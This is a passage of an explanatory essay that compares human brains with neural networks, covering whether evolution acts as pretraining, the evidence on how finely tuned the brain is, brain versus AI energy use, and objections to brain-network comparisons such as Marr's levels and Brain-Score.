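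In the interview with Marblestone, Patel says that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a genome would have room for a thousand of them. A larger cortex also takes little extra information to specify. As Marblestone explains, the code for a transformer with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three.

The best evidence for this proposal comes from a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which mapped the cell types in the mouse brain and found a disproportionate number in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone suggests that a circuit needs distinctive cells to connect correctly without learning, whereas the cortex can repeat a few types and rely on learning. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations.

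These findings suggest which brain regions the genome specifies in most detail, but not that this detail is what makes people learn well. The same regions control breathing, hunger and body temperature, and would probably need many kinds of cell even if they did nothing to guide learning in the cortex. Mice have the same variety of cells and don't learn to talk, so any explanation of human learning needs something that people have and mice lack. Marblestone thinks a few genetic changes to our social instincts and the wiring between regions might be enough to explain the difference.

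The proposal also doesn't imply that the brain is finely tuned, because a reward can work without being exact. If babies liked looking at faces 10 per cent less, they would probably still see plenty of faces. But nobody has measured how precise the brain's rewards need to be.

### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

If evolution was the brain's pretraining, comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair. The LessWrong post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* responds to a friend of its author who thought ChatGPT showed how remarkable it is that children learn language from so little data. It argues that we should compare ChatGPT's training with evolution, and what ChatGPT learns during a conversation with what a person learns during a lifetime. On this view, ChatGPT knows that Lincoln was a president the way a child knows to pull its hand away from a hot oven.

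Others have drawn the same parallel. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, likens gradient descent to evolution, and learning within a prompt to human learning. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, describe language model training as a greatly accelerated form of evolution.

A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the genome is too small for evolution to have finely tuned the brain. The reader estimated that people acquire about 99.9 per cent of the information in their synapses during their lives. Pretraining can store far more data in a model than evolution can store in the genome. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters holds 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times the capacity of a human genome.

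The author eventually accepted most of this and withdrew most of the post. In a list of mistakes at the end, the author admits that the post oversimplified human learning and underrated how much children learn about the world from things other than words. The author also writes there that the strength of an inherited bias is different from its complexity.

That last distinction preserves part of the original idea. A friend might read 500 reviews and tell you only the name of one restaurant. The name contains almost none of what your friend read, but it could spare you many bad meals. Similarly, it may have taken the deaths of countless animals to produce a few wiring rules that contain no facts about the world but make those facts much easier to learn. The author also suggested that synapses may hold less information than their number implies, because a short program can turn into a very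 long list of machine instructions.

Another difference is that when a network is trained, each adjustment builds on earlier ones. An animal's brain makes billions of adjustments during its life, but nearly all of them are lost when it dies, as Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The next generation inherits only the genome, which selection affects only through which animals have offspring.

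Zador's description seems the most accurate, with evolution as an outer loop that sets up the brain and learning as an inner loop that runs during each life. Training a network from random weights has to do what both loops do. A comparison of total data should therefore count evolution to some extent, but a child learning English can't be drawing on anything like the knowledge stored in a pretrained model. If inheritance explains why the child needs so little data, it must do so through a good general design, which the brain has according to the fourth premise.

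### Rewired ferrets and missing hemispheres

A part of the brain precisely designed for one task should do badly at any other. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes towards the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use that area to see.

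This experiment is central to Jacob Cannell's widely read 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. Cannell argues that evolution provided a general learning system, a set of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn everything else. He contrasts this with the view that evolution filled the mind with specialised modules for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. He also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

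The cortex also looks similar almost everywhere, typically with six layers of cells. Zador notes that its visual and auditory areas are wired quite similarly, apart from some peculiarities in each. Many neuroscientists have suspected that the cortex consists of one basic circuit copied many times.

A critic in the comments on Cannell's essay replied that specialised areas appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and that damage to one can permanently remove a single ability. Someone who loses the area for faces, for example, may never recognise faces normally again. On this view, general learning might be only an inefficient backup for when the specialised areas fail.

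Cannell answered that damage to hardware also destroys whatever software the brain has learned to run on it, so such losses don't show that the ability was innate. This is a good reply about adults. The areas could also be in consistent positions because the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in everyone. But Cannell overstated the rewiring evidence by calling it "decisive" against specialised modules in the cortex. The rewired ferrets didn't see as well as normal ones. Crude surgery might be to blame, as Cannell suggests, but visual cortex may also be slightly better suited to vision from the start.

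Children can recover well from large brain injuries. In 2022 Elissa Newport and colleagues reported on 15 teenagers and young adults who had suffered a stroke around birth that damaged the left side of the brain, where most people process language. They processed language in the matching areas on the right side instead, and their language was normal or close to it. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop a child's severe epilepsy, and many of these children can still talk and walk afterwards. They usually lose half their field of vision and the fine use of one hand, and many have lasting learning difficulties.

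These cases are good evidence that language doesn't depend on one exact set of neurons. They are weaker evidence about whether the brain's design is finely tuned, because an injury leaves most of that design intact. The surviving cortex still has the same growth rules, learning rule and rewards, and recovery depends on them.

A uniform cortex could also be finely tuned. Lego bricks fit together wherever you use them because the factory makes them accurate to about a hundredth of a millimetre. If the cortex repeats one circuit everywhere, small changes to that circuit might be harmless or spoil every ability at once. We can't tell which just from knowing that the circuit is general.

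### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect for a primate brain of its size, which is another reason to doubt that evolution specially tuned it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose research produced the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. On this view, evolution didn't have to redesign the brain to get from monkeys to people, and much of the difference is that we have more neurons.

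Zador similarly argues that evolution has had little time to finely tune abilities that only humans have. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and Zador knows of no evidence that our brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

However, primate brains scale differently from rodent brains. As rodents' brains get larger, their neurons get larger too, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the weight. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, while a human brain with about that many weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. When Patel raised this research, Marblestone acknowledged that something about the cortex may have changed to make it scale better. Evolution may therefore have found an unusually good design long before there were people. Neuron counts also don't show whether human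 neurons are connected differently.

### What mutations do

The most direct way to find out whether a design is finely tuned is to change it slightly, and mutations do this all the time. Some have severe effects. In a London family that geneticists studied in the 1990s, about half the members over three generations had great difficulty speaking because of a change to one DNA letter in a gene called *FOXP2*.

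But a tiny change in DNA can cause a large change in the brain. Cutting one wire may silence a radio, but that doesn't show that the wire had to be exactly the right length. Many harmful mutations similarly stop a protein from working altogether.

Better evidence comes from genes that do harm when there is either too little or too much of their product. A girl with one faulty copy of the gene *MECP2* usually develops Rett syndrome and loses speech and the use of her hands. Boys normally have one copy, and those with an extra working one usually have severe intellectual disabilities. The amount of the protein this gene makes therefore has to stay within a fairly narrow range. But doubling the amount is a large change by most standards, so this is weaker evidence of fine tuning than if a 5 per cent increase did the same harm.

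Most mutations don't have such dramatic effects. A child is born with about 60 to 70 that neither parent had, and most children develop normally. Many of these mutations fall in DNA with no known function, so they aren't a fair test of how finely tuned the brain is. But geneticists have linked thousands of common variants to how long people stay in school, and nearly every one has a tiny effect. We hear more about harmful mutations because doctors look for them in people who are ill.

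*Neurogenomics and the role of a large mutational target* reports that genes for the nervous system tend to be large, which gives mutations more places to occur. It hypothesizes that this helps behaviour evolve quickly. That could only work if a fair number of the mutations were harmless or useful.

Whether the brain is finely tuned therefore depends heavily on what we count as a small change and as clear harm. It isn't finely tuned against changes to single letters anywhere in the genome, though parts of it may be against large changes in the amount of an important protein. There is no good estimate for the changes that matter most to the argument, such as making the cortex's learning rule slightly faster or a reward slightly weaker.

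### Whether robustness is itself tuned

The brain might tolerate injuries and mutations because evolution made it tolerant. No brain develops exactly according to plan. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) proposes a model in which the genome sets only the probable strengths of connections between cell types, and each brain is a random draw from the possibilities. If real brains develop this way, a design that needed one exact wiring pattern would almost never work, so evolution would have had to favour designs that work across many patterns.

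Experiments with networks show that design choices can increase robustness. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of a module with 20 to 80 units. The networks had to remember a stream of ones and zeros, for example to determine whether the last 40 digits contained an odd or even number of ones. They set the connections between modules in two ways, by training them directly and by training a small network to generate them, and then altered these connections at random.

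Networks with larger modules withstood the changes better with either method. When the modules had fewer than 60 units, the generated connections also withstood the changes better than the directly trained ones. However, the more robust networks generally had more parameters to train for the same task. If evolution faced a similar trade-off, it had to balance robustness against the number of parameters to be tuned.

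Robustness therefore counts against the claim that the brain's individual connections are finely tuned, but it is compatible with an unusually good set of rules for making them. It doesn't show that those rules are exact, since even a thermostat with imprecise parts can keep a house at 20 degrees when someone opens a window. In Hamidi and colleagues' networks, robustness increased gradually as the modules grew, so the designers didn't have to hit a single size.

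To find out whether the brain's robustness is finely tuned, researchers would have to alter what produces it, such as the number of spare connections a young brain grows, and see how quickly performance falls. Until they do, the evidence better supports the milder claim that the brain is well set than that it is finely tuned.

### Birds and planes

Even if evolution finely tuned the brain, that wouldn't show that intelligence requires fine tuning. In the post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo supposes that a very simple network would be as capable as a person if it had ten times as many neurons as a brain and trained for ten times as long, and argues that if this were true, our brains would still look exactly as they do.

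One reason evolution might refine the brain's design rather than enlarge it is that a huge brain is hard to carry and feed. Evolution also couldn't easily make childhood ten times longer to provide more training, since a young animal that takes longer to grow up has more chances to be eaten, so it helps to build in some behaviour as instinct. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find clever designs without extra testing. If we would expect an intricate brain whether or not intelligence requires one, then finding that the brain is intricate shouldn't change our opinion about what intelligence requires.

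Flight is Kokotajlo's main example. Before the Wright brothers, people couldn't explain how buzzards soared long distances without flapping. Inventors still built aeroplanes without copying most of what birds do. In figures on old engines that an assistant collected for Kokotajlo, powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. A crude design will fly if its engine is strong enough. Kokotajlo considers this only weak evidence about AI, since flight is a single case and may not be typical.

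The argument is compatible with the fourth premise. It even gives reasons to expect the brain to be well tuned, since evolution had to keep it small and train it quickly. But it removes one reason to be impressed by the brain, the idea that nothing less carefully made could have been intelligent. To restore that idea, someone would have to identify a particular feature of the brain and show both that intelligence requires it and that more computing power or a different design can't replace it.

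Zador tried something like this in 2019. He argued that what we call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match them all. Similarly, an aeroplane flies faster than a bird and carries more, but it can't dive into the sea to catch a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. Zador listed language and reasoning among the things that networks couldn't do as well as a four-year-old.

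The design of transformers borrows little from the brain, yet they now hold conversations and prove theorems, so Zador's argument has failed for much of language and reasoning. The outcome is less clear for physical skills. Zador also gave the example of loading a dishwasher, which robots have since done in demonstrations but can't yet do reliably in ordinary homes.

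## What energy use adds to the comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, no more than a dim light bulb. The size of its energy advantage over AI depends on what we count, and the advantage may reflect the brain's hardware more than how well the brain learns, though people often cite the 20-watt figure as proof that the brain is better designed than any AI.

### Twenty years of a brain

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy that 1,000 watts use in an hour. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so growing up takes a brain about:

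20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3,500 kilowatt-hours

A brain also needs a body to keep it alive, and the two together use about 100 watts:

100 watts × 175,000 hours = 17,500 kilowatt-hours

These sums are rough because they apply an adult's rates to childhood. The larger one is about what an average American household uses in 20 months.

For a large AI model, one of the most detailed recent estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It concerns Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The calculation starts with 246 million hours of chip time and a maximum of 0.7 kilowatts per chip. It then roughly doubles the total for other computing equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power losses, and takes three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their maximum:

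246 million × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kilowatt-hours

That much energy would be enough to raise nearly 90,000 brains, or about 18,000 whole people. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's public statements about its chips are vague. Zador and colleagues give a lower figure of about 50 million kilowatt-hours for training a leading language model, which would still be enough for about 14,000 brains.

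Neither figure includes the energy used for experiments or abandoned models. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that final training runs took less than a quarter of the research computing at each of three developers. If the same was true of Grok 4, developing it took more than 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours.

### The energy in one answer

Once a model is trained, each answer takes little energy. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's figure is 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

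AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. The same energy would run a person for these lengths of time:

| Type of prompt | Energy | Brain alone (20 watts) | Whole body (100 watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
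| Message to a free chatbot | 0.6 watt-hours | 1 minute 48 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Prompt to an agent | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

If you spend five minutes writing a reply that a chatbot could have written, your brain alone uses more energy than the chatbot would. An AI agent that does a full day's work from one prompt uses about as much energy as the brain of a person doing the same work, and much less than that person's whole body.

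The comparison changes again if we count only the extra energy that thinking requires. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that demanding mental tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest. That is about 1 extra watt, so 0.6 watt-hours would power 36 minutes of hard thought. By this measure, the brain uses less energy than AI for any answer that takes a person less than about half an hour.

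The Transmitter puts the brain much further ahead, saying that a conversation with ChatGPT needs at least 100 times as much power as an entire brain. But power is the rate of energy use, and here it covers a whole array of chips that can finish an answer in seconds while serving many other people. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds that some prominent energy estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions unlike those in a large commercial service.

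### Altman's comparison with raising a person

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known argument against such energy comparisons in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, he complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, when "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human."

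*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman counted 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, as part of what it takes to train a person. He also included the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person and an already trained model use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

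Altman is right that we should compare training with training and answers with answers. For short written answers, AI may well have caught up with people in energy efficiency, unless we count only the extra energy a person uses to think. But training a model can take far more energy than raising a person. The food a person eats over 20 years provides about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, and Grok 4's final training run used about 18,000 times as much.

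Counting our ancestors' energy use reverses the result. If 100 billion people each lived for 20 years and used 100 watts, they used 1.75 million billion kilowatt-hours in total, over a million times our figure for developing Grok 4. But language models learned from what those people wrote and discovered, so their energy should count towards the models as well as the brain. It makes more sense to compare the research that led to a model with the evolution that led to the brain, but nobody knows how much of the energy that living things have used should count towards evolving a brain.

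MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark. It was also one of O'Connor's examples of talking about people as if they were machines. Another objection is practical, since parents don't feed children to get answers out of them. A colleague eats just as much when someone asks a chatbot instead, so the chatbot's electricity adds to the world's energy use. This matters for the climate, but it has no bearing on whether the brain is remarkable.

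### One copy or a billion users

A trained model can also serve many people, whereas nobody can copy what one person has learned into another person's brain. Training Grok 4 took 310 billion watt-hours, or 1 watt-hour per answer if the model gives 310 billion answers. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each user sent ten prompts a week, ChatGPT would give 310 billion answers in 31 weeks.

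We can spread the energy used to raise a person over their work in the same way. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the 17,500 kilowatt-hours used to raise them add about 220 watt-hours to each hour of work. For a heavily used model, training could easily add less than that.

Dividing a model's training energy among all its users makes sense for calculating how much energy a society needs to get a job done, but not for judging how efficiently the model learned. Just as a student doesn't become better at learning when more people read her essay, a model's training doesn't become more efficient when a billion people later use the result.

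### Why the brain uses so little

Neurons use most of their energy to produce spikes, the brief electrical pulses they send to one another. The Transmitter reports that neurons in the cortex fire about once every ten seconds. Only a small fraction are active at any moment, and a quiet neuron uses less energy.

The brain also saves energy by tolerating errors. Up to 90 per cent of the spikes that reach a synapse can fail to release any of the chemical that carries the signal across. In a computer, a single wrong bit may crash a program, so chips use energy to keep every 0 distinct from every 1.

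The brain's other large energy saving comes from storing information where it is used. A synapse's strength is a stored value that the synapse applies to each signal crossing it. An ordinary chip keeps memory and processing in different places, and Zador and colleagues write that moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates how much energy this movement would take if a graphics chip ran a network as large as the brain. If the connection strengths took up 10¹⁵ bits in memory 3 centimetres away, reading them all once would take nearly 3,000 joules. Reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, as much power as 15,000 brains use. The brain keeps its connection strengths in place and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times less data.

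Engineers can avoid some of this energy use. A chip that has fetched a parameter can use it for many people's requests before fetching the next one, which is one reason busy services use so little energy per answer. Many recent models also activate only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them a little more like the brain.

AI developers have had less reason than evolution to save energy. An animal has to get everything its brain needs from food, whereas electricity is only part of what a developer pays for. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that it assumes, electricity accounted for only about 5 to 13 per cent of that. The chips cost far more, so a developer would often rather waste power than leave them idle.

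### The dispute over physical limits

Cannell makes a much stronger claim, that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit on energy efficiency for something of its size. The relevant limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

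The brain uses far more than this minimum for each signal, but Cannell argues that a real computer can't get near it either. Making a bit reliable takes more energy, and so does sending it along a wire, for every nanometre it travels. Cannell multiplied an estimate of the total length of the brain's wiring by a rate of 10 bits a second and found that signalling alone should need up to about 1 watt. The synapses should need a similar amount. Cannell puts the brain's consumption at about 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

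*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the laws of physics don't require most of this energy use. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, but moving one doesn't. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Physics also doesn't require numbers to be multiplied the way a synapse does it. Cannell's estimate of the energy for one such multiplication is nearly 20,000 times the minimum for doing it digitally. Any obstacle to building a computer more efficient than the brain is therefore an engineering problem, which future inventors may solve.

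Cannell replied that the claim had only been about conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and conceded that the essay should have said so throughout. This is a large concession, because "near the limits of physics" then means something closer to "hard to beat with familiar methods". Even the narrower claim is open to doubt, because a reader calculated in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that an ordinary copper network cable uses much less energy per bit than Cannell's model of wires implies at the cable's voltage.

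Physicists interviewed in 2020 also gave little support to the original claim. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert argues that because the brain uses so much energy, we should presume that evolution strongly optimised it to save energy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Both can be right, because evolution had to work with salty water, membranes and proteins, and it could have made very good use of them while remaining far from what physics allows.

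Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if all of Cannell's physics were correct. We can measure how much energy the brain uses per operation without knowing how many operations thinking requires. The brain could use little energy per operation and still waste energy by performing more operations than necessary, just as a van with the most efficient engine ever built wastes fuel if its driver takes a bad route.

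### Learning or hardware

Moving a trained model to a chip that needs half as much energy does not improve the model's learning, because it gives the same answers as before and learned them from the same data. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. If machines become more energy-efficient than the brain in this way, people will still learn as well as they do now.

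The energy used in training is more informative, because part of it depends on how much data the learner needs:

training energy = number of examples × energy per example

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Dividing a brain's 3,500 kilowatt-hours by that number gives about 0.018 watt-hours per word. Nobody outside xAI knows how many tokens Grok 4 trained on, but for 10 to 100 trillion the figure would be 0.03 to 0.003 watt-hours per token. The brain and the model therefore used roughly similar amounts of energy per word, and the model needed far more in total because it trained on far more words. For language, the gap in training energy is mostly the gap in sample efficiency, so citing both as reasons to admire the brain counts the same evidence twice.

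The brain's energy use per example is lower if we count what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates all of this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would put the brain's energy use per token at least several times below Grok 4's. But the brain could use less energy per token entirely because its neurons rarely fire and its memory is close to its processing, and both could also be true of a poor learner.

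Jamadar's finding supports the same conclusion. If hard thinking adds only 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, then the brain of a teenager who spends years studying calculus uses nearly the same amount of energy as that of one who spends them watching television. Most of the 3,500 kilowatt-hours goes to keeping a brain running, whatever it learns.

The brain's low energy use is good evidence that its hardware is well tuned, at least given the materials evolution had, but very little evidence that its learning is. The hardware could still make the learning more impressive, because a synapse can adjust itself using only the signals that reach it, a restriction that backpropagation doesn't have. If people learn more from each example despite this restriction, evolution solved a harder problem than engineers have had to. But the evidence for that would have to come from how much people learn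 from their data, not from how much energy their brains use.

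## Objections to comparing neural networks with brains

The case for thinking less of the brain and the case for thinking more of it both rely on inferences from machines to brains. Many psychologists and neuroscientists object that neural networks and brains are too different to support such inferences. How much this objection weakens each case depends on the kind of similarity the case requires.

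### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe anything that processes information. The computational level is the problem it solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An abacus and a computer can both add 27 and 35, but they have only the problem in common:

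| Level | Abacus | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find the sum | Find the sum |
| Procedure | Add ones and tens, carrying every ten | Add in binary, carrying every two |
| Physical parts | Beads, rods and fingers | Transistors |

The argument for thinking less of the brain usually assumes, in its third step, that the brain does things the same way as the machine. Studying a computer wouldn't show how people use an abacus, even though both can be used for arithmetic.

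The argument for thinking more highly of the brain depends less on whether brains and neural networks work in similar ways. Its third premise is that people learn from less data than neural networks do, and we can compare how much data two learners use as long as both face the same problem. Similarly, a teacher can tell that one student learned French in fewer lessons than another without knowing how either of them studies.

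It can be hard to establish even that a neural network and a brain solve the same problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model's problem as its training objective, predicting the next token. Children don't learn to talk in order to predict text, and adults seem to be worse at predicting it than a small model from 2019. The comparison works only if we describe the problem more broadly, for example as learning to hold a conversation, and test both learners on that.

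The argument for thinking more highly of the brain also treats engineers' long search as evidence that good settings are rare. This part of the argument does depend on brains and networks learning in somewhat similar ways. A deep network can fail to learn because the variance of its starting weights is half what it should be. If the brain doesn't learn by gradient descent, this sensitivity is little evidence of how precisely evolution had to set anything.

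*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* makes a related distinction between functional models, which capture a system's behaviour, mechanistic models, which recreate how it works, and replicas, which do both as accurately as possible. Nobody thinks a language model is a replica of a brain. Most of the objections below are reasons to doubt that it is even a mechanistic model, so they mainly challenge the case for thinking less of the brain.

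### Neurons are not units

A unit in a network adds up its inputs and applies one simple formula to the total. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers of units to do it. A brain atlas published in 2023 distinguished more than 3,000 types of human brain cell, whereas a typical network has only a few kinds of unit. Chemicals such as dopamine can also change how whole groups of neurons respond. In the visual system, later areas send many signals back to earlier ones, while most networks that recognise photographs pass signals only forwards.

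These differences are at Marr's lowest level, and different physical parts can carry out the same procedure. If one neuron can compute what a small network computes, the brain might need fewer neurons than a network needs units. But some differences could affect the procedure itself. A brain area that receives feedback can revise its first interpretation of a blurred shape once later areas have identified the whole scene, and a network that only passes signals forwards can't do that.

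The best-known objection of this kind is that backpropagation has no known counterpart in the brain. To see why it is a problem, consider a chain of two connections, where an input *x* passes through a connection of strength *w*₁ and then one of strength *w*₂:

output = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*

If the loss is the square of the error, the slope that tells the program how to change *w*₁ is:

slope for *w*₁ = 2 × error × *w*₂ × *x*

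A synapse in the position of *w*₁ could respond to *x*, because that signal passes through it. But the correction it should make also depends on *w*₂, the strength of a different synapse further along. If *w*₂ is negative, the correction has to go in the opposite direction. A computer can look up *w*₂ in its memory, but synapses mostly carry signals one way, so the brain would seem to need a second set of connections that run backwards and have exactly matching strengths. In 1989 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, gave this sort of difficulty as a reason to think backpropagation is an unrealistic account of the brain.

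The match may not have to be exact. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced *w*₂ in the backward calculation with a fixed random number, and did the same throughout larger networks. The networks still learned, because the forward connections gradually came to roughly agree with the random backward ones. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that such methods did much worse than backpropagation at recognising a large and varied set of photographs.

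The objection that the brain has no known counterpart to the way networks learn is weaker than it was in 1989. Research on mice that learned to control a pattern on a screen has since shown that the brain can send different corrections to different neurons. The lack of a known counterpart still leaves a gap in any argument that people learn as networks do. It doesn't weaken the claim that people need less data, and if anything it makes that claim more interesting, since the brain might be using a method that engineers haven't found.

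### An elephant's skin on a cat

Two systems can also behave alike for different reasons. Deep networks are often called the best models of biological vision, mostly because they classify photographs more accurately than other models do and are the best at predicting brain activity and the mistakes people make. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) reply that a network could do all of this while using quite different features of the pictures from those people use.

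Experiments that change one feature at a time can show which features matter. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only about 22 per cent of a standard network's. Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference, because real cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur.

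Malhotra and colleagues marked each training photograph with a single pixel that identified what was in it. Networks came to depend on the pixel and made many mistakes when it conflicted with the rest of the picture. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers kept the parts of an object the same but swapped which were above and which were below. This changed people's answers but not the network's.

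Some apparent similarities have also shrunk under closer study. Adversarial images are designed to fool a network, and some look like meaningless patterns to people. An earlier study reported that people could often guess how a network would label these images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed that study's data and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, which depended on the choice of images, and none for images made by some well-known methods.

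These are good reasons not to infer a shared procedure from accuracy alone, but several of the failures were specific to particular networks. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues, points out that later networks have overcome many past failures. For example, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified images by shape in about 87 per cent of cases, much closer to the human figure of 96 per cent.

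Networks also sometimes pass the kind of test that Bowers and colleagues ask for. When researchers raise both the contrast and the variability of a picture, people become more confident even when they are no more accurate. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports the same pattern in networks not designed to show it. The study suggests that the effect may come from the pictures rather than from anything special about the system processing them. If so, the similarity is real but doesn't reveal much about the brain.

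Language models raise a further difficulty because they learned from text that people wrote. The researcher Jake Russin says in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that this makes it hard to know whether a humanlike answer comes from shared principles or from imitation. The problem is greater for Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments and proposed as a unified model of human cognition. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that this doesn't show that it arrives at them as people do.

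### How to score a network against a brain

Researchers can try to solve this problem by comparing activity inside the network with activity inside the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) explains how the best-known benchmark, Brain-Score, does this for vision. Researchers show pictures to monkeys and record neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects. They show the same pictures to a network and reduce the activity of each layer to a smaller set of numbers. They then use linear regression to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches each neuron's responses. Finally, they use the best-fitting layer to predict responses that weren't used in the regression. The more of the variation in those responses it predicts, the higher the score.

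An invented example shows how a high score can mislead. Suppose a neuron responds to long shapes, while a unit in a network responds to the colour yellow. The regression uses the first four pictures below and finds a formula that fits them perfectly:

predicted spikes = 2 + 18 × unit's activity

| Picture | Neuron's spikes | Unit's activity | Predicted spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 20 | 1 | 20 |
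| Yellow pencil | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blueberry | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lemon | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Cucumber | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The formula would also score perfectly on new pictures of bananas and tomatoes. Only the lemon and the cucumber show that the neuron and the unit respond to different things, and a collection of photographs may include too few pictures like these.

Good predictions of brain activity don't seem to show which network design the brain resembles. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. All nine predicted the activity well once the researchers had trained them and fitted them to the brain data.

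Networks that recognise objects more accurately do not always match the brain better. Linsley and colleagues report that the match between networks and neurons improved with accuracy until networks were right about 70 per cent of the time on the ImageNet photographs, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks then matched the neurons less well. A network from 2023 that recognised objects better than people did matched monkey neurons no better than a much less accurate one from 2019.

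To find out why, the researchers had people mark the parts of pictures they found most useful for recognising an object. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other parts, such as backgrounds and even watermarks. Training networks to use the parts people had marked considerably improved their match with neurons. Networks can therefore become more like brains, but in vision, getting better at the task is no longer enough to make this happen.

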